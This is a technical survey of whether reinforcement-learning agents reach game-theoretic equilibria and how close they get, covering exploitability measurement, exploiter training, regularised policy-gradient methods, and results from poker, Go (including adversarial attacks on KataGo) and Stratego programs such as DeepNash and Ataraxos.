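When play settles, Q(a) equals the payoff of a divided by α, so the players are at a logit quantal response equilibrium with temperature α/β, not a Nash equilibrium. Sanders and colleagues calculate that when players have unrelated interests and very many actions, play settles only if this temperature exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players. The temperature is measured in units of the typical spread of an action's payoff when the opponents mix evenly.

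| Players | Lowest temperature at which play settles | Extra probability of an action that is one unit better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 83% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 54% |
| 5 | 3.30 | 35% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 22% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 6% |

A hundred such players settle only if they nearly ignore their payoffs. Settling under that condition is no sign that they are near a Nash equilibrium, and neither study measured how much the players could gain by deviating. The figures for many players come from a calculation that assumes infinitely many actions. The simulations stopped at five players, where they matched the calculation only roughly. When the players' interests were aligned, those with long memories settled at one of several fixed points instead of behaving chaotically.

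Other learning rules also fail to converge in similar games. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for best-reply cycles, in which two players who keep best-responding to each other's last move return to where they started. When each player has ten actions and the correlation between their payoffs is −0.7, 97.3% of random games have at least one such cycle. In 1,000 random games with 20 actions, the relative size of the cycles predicted fairly well how often six learning rules, including fictitious play and a simple form of reinforcement learning, failed to converge.

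Small changes in the learning rule can determine whether players reach an equilibrium. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies players who best-respond one at a time. In large random games, they almost never reach a pure Nash equilibrium if they take turns in a fixed order, but almost always reach one, when it exists, if the order is random. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) explains why random order works in most games with many players. Sequences of best responses usually connect every other profile to every pure equilibrium, so players moving in random order eventually reach one. The same paper proves that no simple rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Reaching one through random-order play may also take very long, and many games of hidden information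 have no pure equilibrium.

### Random games and designed ones

A random game with ten players and ten actions each requires 100 billion independent payoffs. Payoffs in real games, including markets and card games, instead follow from short rules. Similar actions tend to have similar consequences, and many policies in a game tree earn exactly the same payoff. A random draw almost never produces an exactly zero-sum game or a potential game, but the first class includes poker, the second includes many traffic problems, and learning has convergence guarantees in both.

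Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work on random ecosystems in the 1970s. May found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, which led ecologists to ask what makes real ones different. Random games can serve as a similar baseline for real games. They show that convergence depends on some feature of the game, such as opposed interests or a potential function, but they don't show how often real games have such a feature.

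Such a structure isn't always enough. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that multiplicative weights can produce chaos in congestion games, even though the agents' interests are strongly aligned. The time average of the population's behaviour still converges, but the fluctuations make everyone worse off.

The cause is overshooting. In the two-route example with the steady slowdown, suppose all drivers start with the same odds of taking the highway and each day change their log-odds by η times the minutes the highway would have saved them. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies their distance from it by 1 − 10η. If η is 0.1, the drivers settle almost at once. If η is 0.3, the distance doubles each day and changes sign, so the drivers swing between a crowded highway and an empty one. The guarantees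 for potential games rule this out by requiring small steps. A developer can impose small steps on a single training program, but not on competing firms that each choose their own learning rate.

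## How can one tell how close trained agents are to an equilibrium?

Theory rarely guarantees that a training run ends near an equilibrium, so researchers have to measure how close it came. NashConv is the natural measure, but computing it requires solving a POMDP for every agent, which is intractable in general.

### Exact calculation

If the game tree is small enough, a program can find an exact best response by working backward through the whole tree from the last decisions. At each information set of the deviating player, it weights each node by the probability that chance and the fixed policies lead there, then picks the action with the highest weighted return. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

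Leduc poker, a common test game, has only 936 information sets, according to *StratFormer* (2026). The code released with *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computes exact exploitability for five much larger two-player games: a version of Liar's Dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports exact exploitability for games over 10,000 times larger than Leduc. The Texas hold'em figures below come from *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020).

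| Two-player game | Approximate size | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 936 information sets | 30 millionths of a second |
| The five games of Rudolph and colleagues | 6 to 27 million information sets | 30 to 90 seconds |
| Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes | 10^14 decision points | barely feasible |
| Texas hold'em with free bet sizes | 10^160 decision points | out of reach |

Rudolph and colleagues argue that results in tiny games are poor evidence about large ones. In Leduc poker, a learner revisits the same few situations and needs very precise probabilities in each, while in a large game it needs a reasonable policy for a vast number of situations it has never seen. Yet researchers still usually measure exploitability in small games. *BluffJAX* (2026), a library of hidden-information games, reports it only for Kuhn and Leduc poker.

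### Training an exploiter

In larger games, researchers freeze all the agents except one, train a fresh learner in that agent's place, and record how much more it earns. The frozen agents no longer adapt, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies. If the learner ends up with policy π̂ᵢ, its gain is

δ̂ᵢ = Vᵢ(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ δᵢ(π),

because no policy earns more than a best response. The largest gain that any exploiter achieves is therefore a lower bound on ε. Failed exploiters never give an upper bound, however many there are. An upper bound takes an exact calculation or a theorem, such as the regret bound for CFR.

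A weak exploiter can understate how far the cautious pair in Kuhn poker is from equilibrium. Player 2 could gain 1/3 of a chip per hand, all of it by bluffing with the jack after player 1 checks, which makes player 1 fold the queen. An exploiter that makes this bluff only half the time gains 1/6, and one that never learns it gains nothing. If player 1's exploiter doesn't learn to bluff with the jack either, the measured NashConv is 0 instead of 1/2, and the cautious pair appears to be an exact equilibrium.

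In Liar's Poker, players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands combined. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tested Solly, a program for the three-player game, by training a separate exploiter for each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. A successful bid earns 2 units. The exploiters won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The payoffs of three copies of Solly add up to zero, so 0.25 is also the average gain from deviating. This means ε is at least about 0.25 and NashConv is at least about 0.75. An exploiter network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size was not the limit, but a different learning algorithm might have found larger gains.

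An exploiter's gain also depends on its settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies a related problem, in which learned adversaries attack a single reinforcement learning agent. It tested six defences against 432 configurations of one type of attacker and found that the best configurations for one defence often failed against another. Comparing two sets of agents by their exploiters' gains is therefore fair only if the exploiters are about equally well tuned to each set. A researcher who tries hundreds of exploiters should also retest the best one on new episodes, because its score is probably partly due to luck.

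### Poker programs that lost more than they would by folding

By 2016, the best programs for two-player Texas hold'em with free bet sizes solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. The top three programs in that year's main computer competition finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested two of these three and two older programs with a method called local best response.

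Local best response needs no training, but it must be able to query the program's strategy. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the opponent could hold and updates these by Bayes' rule after every action. It then values each possible bet on the assumption that, unless the opponent folds at once, both players will check or call until the end. If the pot is P and there is no earlier bet to match, a bet of b is worth

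f·P + (1 − f)·[w(P + b) − (1 − w)b],

where f is the probability that the opponent folds and w is the probability of winning if it doesn't. With P = 10, b = 10, f = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the bet is worth 4.5. If the overall chance of winning is 35%, checking is worth only 3.5, so the method bets.

It won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of the four programs. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, so all four would have done better against a worst-case opponent by folding every time.

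In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the exploiter. Against one of the older programs, local best response won 0.62 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start, and 5.06 when it had to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds. Its short-sighted rule made it bet too early, before it had learned much about the opponent's hand. Against another program, which did not group hands together, local best response lost 0.54 when limited to a few bet sizes, although an exact best response with the same bet sizes wins 0.09. With more bet sizes, it won 2.40.

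### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule with a learned one that works in many games. Their exploiter, approximate best response, searches ahead and evaluates positions with a neural network trained on its own games against the frozen opponent. It samples the hidden cards with the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy. In Leduc and Liar's Dice, it found between 86% and almost 100% of the true NashConv. In Leduc this took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation, so the method makes sense only where the exact calculation is impossible.

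They also compared the two methods on simple opponents in a version of Texas hold'em with few bet sizes. The table gives the share of the true NashConv that each method found.

| Frozen opponent | Local best response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 99% | 69% |
| Acts at random | 65% | 99% |

Local best response assumes that the opponent will keep calling, which is true of the first opponent but not the second. Using several kinds of exploiter and keeping the highest gain is safer than relying on one.

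In chess, approximate best response learned to beat a self-play program that had trained for 50,000 updates, but it found no way to exploit versions trained for 100,000 or more. The standard chess program Stockfish still beat those versions at its higher settings. Timbers and colleagues think that the method never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from.

### Superhuman Go programs

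The clearest evidence that a program can be superhuman on average and still be highly exploitable comes from Go, although Go has no hidden information. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and progressing to stronger ones. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

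An adversary trained to beat KataGo won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million visits per move. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both sides play each colour equally often, a 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

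Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without noticing the weakness.

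KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a new version at 32 visits, but after more training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and found new attacks that beat each one. Against KataGo's December 2023 network, a retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Another version of the attack won 78% of games against a program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer.

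As one defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, though only 4% when it used 4,096. Some intermediate versions of KataGo had looked robust because the adversaries trained against them rarely won. The last adversary beat every version, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

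Exploitability is a coarse measure in such games. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play can be just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also reporting how much training it takes to find an exploit. By that measure the defences helped somewhat, since KataGo took more training to beat with them in place.

### Payoff tables of trained policies

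Empirical game-theoretic analysis starts from a collection of policies instead of a single profile. Researchers simulate the combinations of these policies, record the average payoffs in a table, and solve the table as a one-shot game.

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives an example in which three bidders compete in three successive auctions. Each bids a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium among these three strategies. In a further simulation, switching to 0.4 earns 50.5, so it remains an equilibrium when 0.4 is also allowed. But the comparison doesn't include bidding 0.2 or a policy that plans ahead for later auctions, and either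 might earn more.

An equilibrium of the table therefore only rules out gains from switching to policies in the table. Adding policies can raise the largest gain from deviating but never lower it, so the table, like an exploiter, gives a lower bound on ε. Researchers often combine the two methods, as Konicki and colleagues did, by repeatedly adding exploiters of the table's equilibrium to the table and solving it again. In a finite game, this process eventually reaches a true equilibrium if the best responses are exact, but if they are learned, it may stop early because the exploiter failed to find a profitable deviation.

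The payoffs in the table are also only estimates. If each is within e of its true value, a player at an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may still gain up to 2e by switching to another policy in the table. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires about 40,000 episodes for each of the table's 27 combinations to make e = 0.01 with 95% confidence.

The number of policy combinations grows quickly. Twenty players with ten policies each have 10^20 combinations, or about ten million if the players are interchangeable. Checking one given combination without randomisation takes much less computation, because there are only 180 ways for a single player to switch policy. Analysts can also let a few players stand for many. Wellman and colleagues describe work by Brinkman that used four or six players to model financial markets with up to 216 traders.

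### Rewards and win rates

Reports of training runs often rely on weaker evidence, such as a reward curve that has stopped rising. When one network plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its average reward across the two sides is zero throughout training, so the curve is flat whether or not the policy is near an equilibrium. In other games, the curve may flatten because agents have stopped exploring, or because their policies are cycling without changing the average reward.

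Wins against people are weak evidence too. Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand against two elite human players, but the standard error over 100 hands was 0.15, so Dewey and colleagues could not rule out that the sides were equally good. An edge of that size would take about 300 hands to reach two standard errors. Even a clear win would not have revealed the weakness the exploiters found, because people don't usually play thousands of games looking for a single flaw.

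An agent can beat its earlier versions without getting closer to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program could switch from always playing rock to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but all are as exploitable as possible.

Testing agents against fixed opponents has a similar problem. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's quirks but are easy to exploit themselves. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) tracks a program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by its rating against a fixed opponent, and calls this measure "useful but flawed". Even a near-equilibrium opponent can fail to exploit most of an agent's weaknesses. In an experiment by Timbers and colleagues,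 a near-equilibrium program for Leduc poker won 0.72 per game from an agent trained by a policy-gradient method, while a best response would have won 2.39.

### Many agents, and groups of agents

A full check requires training one exploiter per agent, or one per type if some agents are interchangeable. A market with 50 different traders needs 50 training runs, or 1,000 if each exploiter is trained with 20 different settings. Small gains are also hard to detect. If an agent's reward has a standard deviation of 1 per episode, a gain of 0.01 reaches two standard errors only after about 40,000 episodes. Testing a random sample of agents takes fewer training runs, but it can miss the one agent that has a lot to gain.

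Even an exact NashConv of zero does not rule out that a group of agents could gain by deviating together. For example, the two rescuers who follow their own signals can do better only by switching together.

Groups can also gain at the expense of others. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from both others' pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by deviating alone, so NashConv is zero. But two of them can agree in advance to always choose heads, without needing to communicate during play. The third then differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average, while the other two each gain 1/2.

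In a strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, no group can make all its members better off by deviating together. Many games have no such equilibrium, and checking for one takes a lot of computation because 20 agents form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. Researchers can train exploiters that control several agents at once, but if those agents can't share what they see, finding their best joint policy is a Dec-POMDP, which is harder than the single-agent problem. The test of Solly covered only deviations by one player, so it doesn't show how much two cooperating opponents could win from a single copy of Solly.

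## How close does reinforcement learning get in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information?

Two-player zero-sum games are the most favourable case for learning an equilibrium. All equilibria have the same value and are interchangeable, so the learners don't need to agree on which one to play. If both keep their regret low, their average policies are close to an equilibrium.

An equilibrium policy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. If the game is worth v to player 1, the policy earns at least v on average in the first seat and at least −v in the second. A policy with exploitability e loses at most e per game on average across the two seats. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a worst-case opponent scores at most 55% against a policy with exploitability 0.1, counting draws as half a win.

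Small games of this kind don't need reinforcement learning, because counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) can traverse the whole game tree. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the tree is too large to traverse and a neural network has to generalise from the situations it was trained on to similar ones.

### Best responses to past play

Johannes Heinrich and David Silver adapted fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, to neural networks in 2016. Their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gives each player two networks:

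1. A best-response network learns by Q-learning which actions earn the most against the opponent.
2. An average network learns to imitate the actions that the best-response network has chosen over the whole of training.
3. In each episode, a player uses its best-response network with a small probability, such as 0.1, and its average network otherwise.
4. After training, the player keeps only the average network.

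Since opponents mostly use their average networks, the best-response network trains against roughly the opponent that fictitious play requires. The average network must learn from a fair sample of all past choices, because if it learned only from recent ones, it would follow the latest best response and play would cycle.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds a table of payoffs between policies. In each round, it computes the table's equilibrium, trains a best response to that equilibrium with deep reinforcement learning, and adds the response to the table. In rock-paper-scissors, if the table starts with only rock, PSRO adds paper and then scissors. The table's equilibrium is "always rock" in the first round and "always paper" in the second, and both are as exploitable as possible. In the third round, the equilibrium is an even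 mix of all three, which has an exploitability of zero.

A larger game may need far more rounds, and each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the exact version of this method can take exponentially many rounds.

### Predicting regrets with a network

CFR stores a regret for every action at every information set, which takes too much memory in a large game. Deep versions of CFR train a network to predict the regrets instead. In each round, the program samples parts of the game, estimates the regrets at the histories it visits, trains the network on these estimates, and uses regret matching to turn the predictions into the next policy. Another network then learns to imitate the average policy, because CFR's convergence guarantee applies to that policy.

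Regrets are hard to estimate from episodes because the learner sees only one continuation in each. To correct for the continuations it did not sample, it must divide the result by the probability of the one it sampled. After 20 choices among three equally likely actions, that probability is about 1 in 3.5 billion. The estimate is therefore zero in almost every episode and enormous in a few, which makes it very hard for a network to learn.

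ESCHER, a 2023 method by Stephen McAleer and colleagues, avoids this division by training another network to estimate the value of each position. But Rudolph and colleagues point out that it has to explore by choosing actions uniformly at random, which seldom leads to the situations that matter when good players face each other.

### How a penalty stops the spiral

Regularised policy-gradient methods penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, or magnet, and don't need to average past policies. Matching pennies shows why the penalty helps. Let x and y again be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Without a penalty, gradient steps of size 1/8 made the squared distance from equilibrium grow by a quarter each round.

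Suppose the reference policies show heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b. Subtract (x − a)² from player 1's return and (y − b)² from player 2's. With the same step size, the updates become

x ← x + y/2 − (x − a)/4 and y ← y − x/2 − (y − b)/4.

They leave only the point x = (a + 2b)/5, y = (b − 2a)/5 unchanged. Each round multiplies the squared distance from this point by (3/4)² + (1/2)² = 13/16, so play now spirals inwards.

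This point is an equilibrium of the penalised game, not of matching pennies, but it is only 45% as far from the true equilibrium as the reference policies were. The players can therefore make it their new reference and repeat the process. The table starts from the same policies as the earlier example, in which play spiralled outwards.

| Resets so far | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Exploitability |
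|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.460 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.484 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.005 |

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which Julien Pérolat and colleagues developed in 2021, uses such resets. Its penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)),

which is close to 2(x − a)² for two actions with probabilities near one half. As *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) sets it out, each player's reward changes from rᵢ to

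rᵢ − η log(πᵢ/ρᵢ) + η log(π₋ᵢ/ρ₋ᵢ),

where η is the strength of the penalty and each ratio compares the probabilities of the action just taken. Each player pays for its own straying and receives what the opponent pays, so the penalised game is still zero-sum.

Magnetic mirror descent also limits how far the policy can move in one update. If q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the next policy is the π that maximises

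Σₐ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where η is now a step size. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights, which spirals outwards in matching pennies. A positive α also pulls the policy towards the magnet at each update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the method converges linearly to a quantal response equilibrium, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. The method was also the first standard reinforcement learning algorithm to perform about as well as CFR in games small enough for tables.

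According to *NashDreamer* (2026), R-NaD is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet and α remains somewhat exploitable however long it runs. Gradually lowering α or letting the magnet follow the policy can reduce this bias.

However, according to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, the convergence results for changing the magnet or weakening the penalty apply to strategies written as whole plans or as probabilities of action sequences. Large programs instead apply the penalty separately at each decision, which works surprisingly well. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* cites proofs that a regularised policy gradient reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but this guarantee is of little use when a game has an astronomical number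 of states.

### Seven thousand training runs

For years, most researchers assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods could not work in these games. Rudolph and colleagues doubted this because magnetic mirror descent closely resembles standard methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO raises the expected return, keeps the policy random with an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update.

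They compared seven algorithms on their five benchmark games: Liar's Dice and two hidden-move versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex. For each algorithm on each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then retrained the best five with ten new seeds each. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

| Algorithm | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
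| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus | Lowest exploitability, with little difference between them |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a reference policy that resets | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Growing table of policies | Poor, apart from occasional success in one game |
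| ESCHER | Deep CFR | Poor in every game |

Direct matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking. PSRO succeeded only occasionally, in a version of Hex where player 1 has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so an equilibrium doesn't require mixing. In the other version of Hex, half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

The weight of the entropy bonus may explain why earlier studies found PPO weak. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, but popular reinforcement learning libraries set the weight between 0 and 0.01. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, also said in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field had not done the engineering needed to evaluate its algorithms rigorously.

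The comparison has important limits. Four of the five games are similar, and it tested only one algorithm each for fictitious play, growing tables and CFR, although dozens of variants exist. The starting values may also have favoured the winning policy-gradient methods. Their entropy weight came from earlier work on games of this kind, while most of NFSP's settings came from an example for the much smaller Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues do not regard their hypothesis as proven, but their results overturned the assumption that these games require a specialised algorithm.

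The top-ranked methods could still be far from equilibrium. While checking their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained exploiters against magnetic mirror descent in two of the games. They also ran several methods that traverse the whole game, for 512 iterations each. The table compares the resulting exploitabilities.

| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fictitious play | 0.10 | 0.19 |
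| CFR | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| CFR that discounts early regrets | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with a neural network | about 0.14 or more | about 0.20 or more |

A worst-case opponent would therefore score at least 57% against the network in phantom tic-tac-toe and at least 60% in abrupt Dark Hex. The whole-game methods got much closer to equilibrium, but they need the game's rules and must visit every information set. The network trained for only 10 million steps, so it can't have visited all 27 million information sets in abrupt Dark Hex. Exploitability was still falling when training stopped.

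### When most actions are bad

An entropy bonus pulls the policy equally towards every action, including terrible ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which a player must cross a small grid to reach a square marked rock, paper or scissors before time runs out. Most routes miss all three squares, which forfeits the game, and a forfeit is penalised more heavily than a loss.

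With a strong entropy bonus, PPO keeps forfeiting. As the bonus weakens, the policy learns to reach the squares, but the bonus is then too weak to keep it mixing among them, so it ends up choosing the same one almost every time.

Their remedy is a magnet that follows the policy. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the magnet's parameters change after each update by

θ_magnet ← (1 − τ) θ_magnet + τ θ.

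Once the policy stops forfeiting, the magnet soon stops pulling it towards forfeits but still gives weight to the good actions that the policy has recently used. In the grid game, the new method converged within 2 million steps, whereas PPO with a steadily weakening entropy bonus learned almost nothing for the first 7 million. The new method did better in all the games with added bad actions and about as well or better in the ordinary ones. However, the underlying games were small: Kuhn poker, four-card Goofspiel and a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs.

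The magnet was usually less exploitable than the latest policy. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, also found that averaging a network's parameters over training gave a stronger player. Their program for Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information, learned by policy-gradient self-play in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, but these scores don't measure how exploitable it is.

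### Stratego

Stratego is a board game for two players, each with 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. A piece reveals its rank only in battle, and a player usually wins by capturing the opponent's flag. The game has about 10^535 possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A player may face more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, compared with 1,326 possible opposing hands in Texas hold'em.

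DeepMind's DeepNash applied R-NaD to Stratego in 2022. It learned entirely by self-play and chose its moves with a neural network, without searching ahead. *Stratego Master*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against people on the website Gravon, where it ranked third.

At the 2023 Stratego world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. Many had taken its earlier results as proof that AI had mastered the game, and Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, said in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he expected it to do very well at a world championship. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports that most strong players had left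 Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents there didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed policy.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) presented Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players by a wide margin. *Nature* published the research in September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

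| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Games played in training | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |
| Search during play | None | About 1.3 seconds per move |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The cost of DeepNash is an estimate by the developers of Ataraxos, based partly on the memory of one of DeepNash's creators.

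The main test was a series of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for every win or draw.

Ataraxos's training resembled magnetic mirror descent. It began with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduced both. If the pull weakened too slowly, the program remained mediocre. If it weakened too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became too predictable to keep learning, and was often easy to exploit.

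### Search during play

A chess program can search ahead from the current position regardless of how it arose. With hidden information, the program must take the earlier play into account, because it has to estimate what the opponent holds, and that estimate depends on how the opponent would have played each possible holding.

A search can fail even with a correct belief. At the Kuhn poker equilibrium with α = 1/3, player 1 loses one chip on average with the jack whether it bets or checks, so a search that picks the best action might bet every time. An opponent who expected this would always call with the queen, raising player 1's average loss from 1/18 to 5/18 of a chip per hand. The search has to mix bets and checks in the right proportions, because how often a player bluffs with the jack affects how much it can win with the king.

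Earlier poker programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL handle hidden information by tracking the probability of every hand each player could hold, given the public cards and the betting. They build a tree a few moves deep from the current position and use a neural network to estimate the values at its ends, which depend on all these probabilities. They then run a method such as CFR on the tree to find a policy for every hand, choose an action from the policy for their actual hand, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. This is feasible for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, but not for the 10^33 possible arrangements of a player's pieces in Stratego.

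Ataraxos samples some of the possible arrangements instead. Before each move, it does the following:

1. A belief network, trained on self-play games, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays out many continuations from these arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, with its move network playing both sides.
3. A value network estimates the result at the end of each continuation, and the program averages the estimates for each candidate.
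4. The program applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision and draws its move from the updated policy.

The last step is an extra training update for a single position. It pulls the new policy towards both the move network's policy and a random one, so the search doesn't simply choose the move with the highest estimate.

Beliefs matter because an opponent's moves give information about its hidden pieces. Suppose a hidden piece chases one of your strong pieces, and that before the chase it had a 20% chance of being stronger than yours. If stronger pieces would chase yours 60% of the time and weaker ones 10% of the time, the chance is now 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 60%. A program that assumed the opponent moved at random would still put it at 20%.

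*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the search contributed. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the move network | 1733 |

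Search helped even with crude beliefs. Learned beliefs probably helped more, though the margins of error overlap slightly. Without the pull towards the move network, search made the program much weaker than it was with no search. The developers explain that search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

The belief network assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so its estimates may be wrong when the opponent plays very differently. The developers tried to reduce this problem by training the network to handle unfamiliar positions better.

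*General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro uses a different form of search from Ataraxos, so search under hidden information can be scaled up without the methods behind Ataraxos.

### How exploitable are the Stratego programs?

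No one can calculate the exact exploitability of DeepNash or Ataraxos, because Stratego is too large. Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash's play "converges to a Nash equilibrium", but the proof for R-NaD does not show how close the trained network came to one. DeepMind told the developers of Ataraxos that DeepNash's code no longer works, so no one can now train an exploiter against it either.

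The evidence for Ataraxos is better but still indirect. Niemeijer had time and good reason to look for a weakness, and his poor results suggest the program has none that a top player can find in 20 games. But KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years until researchers trained an adversary to find it.

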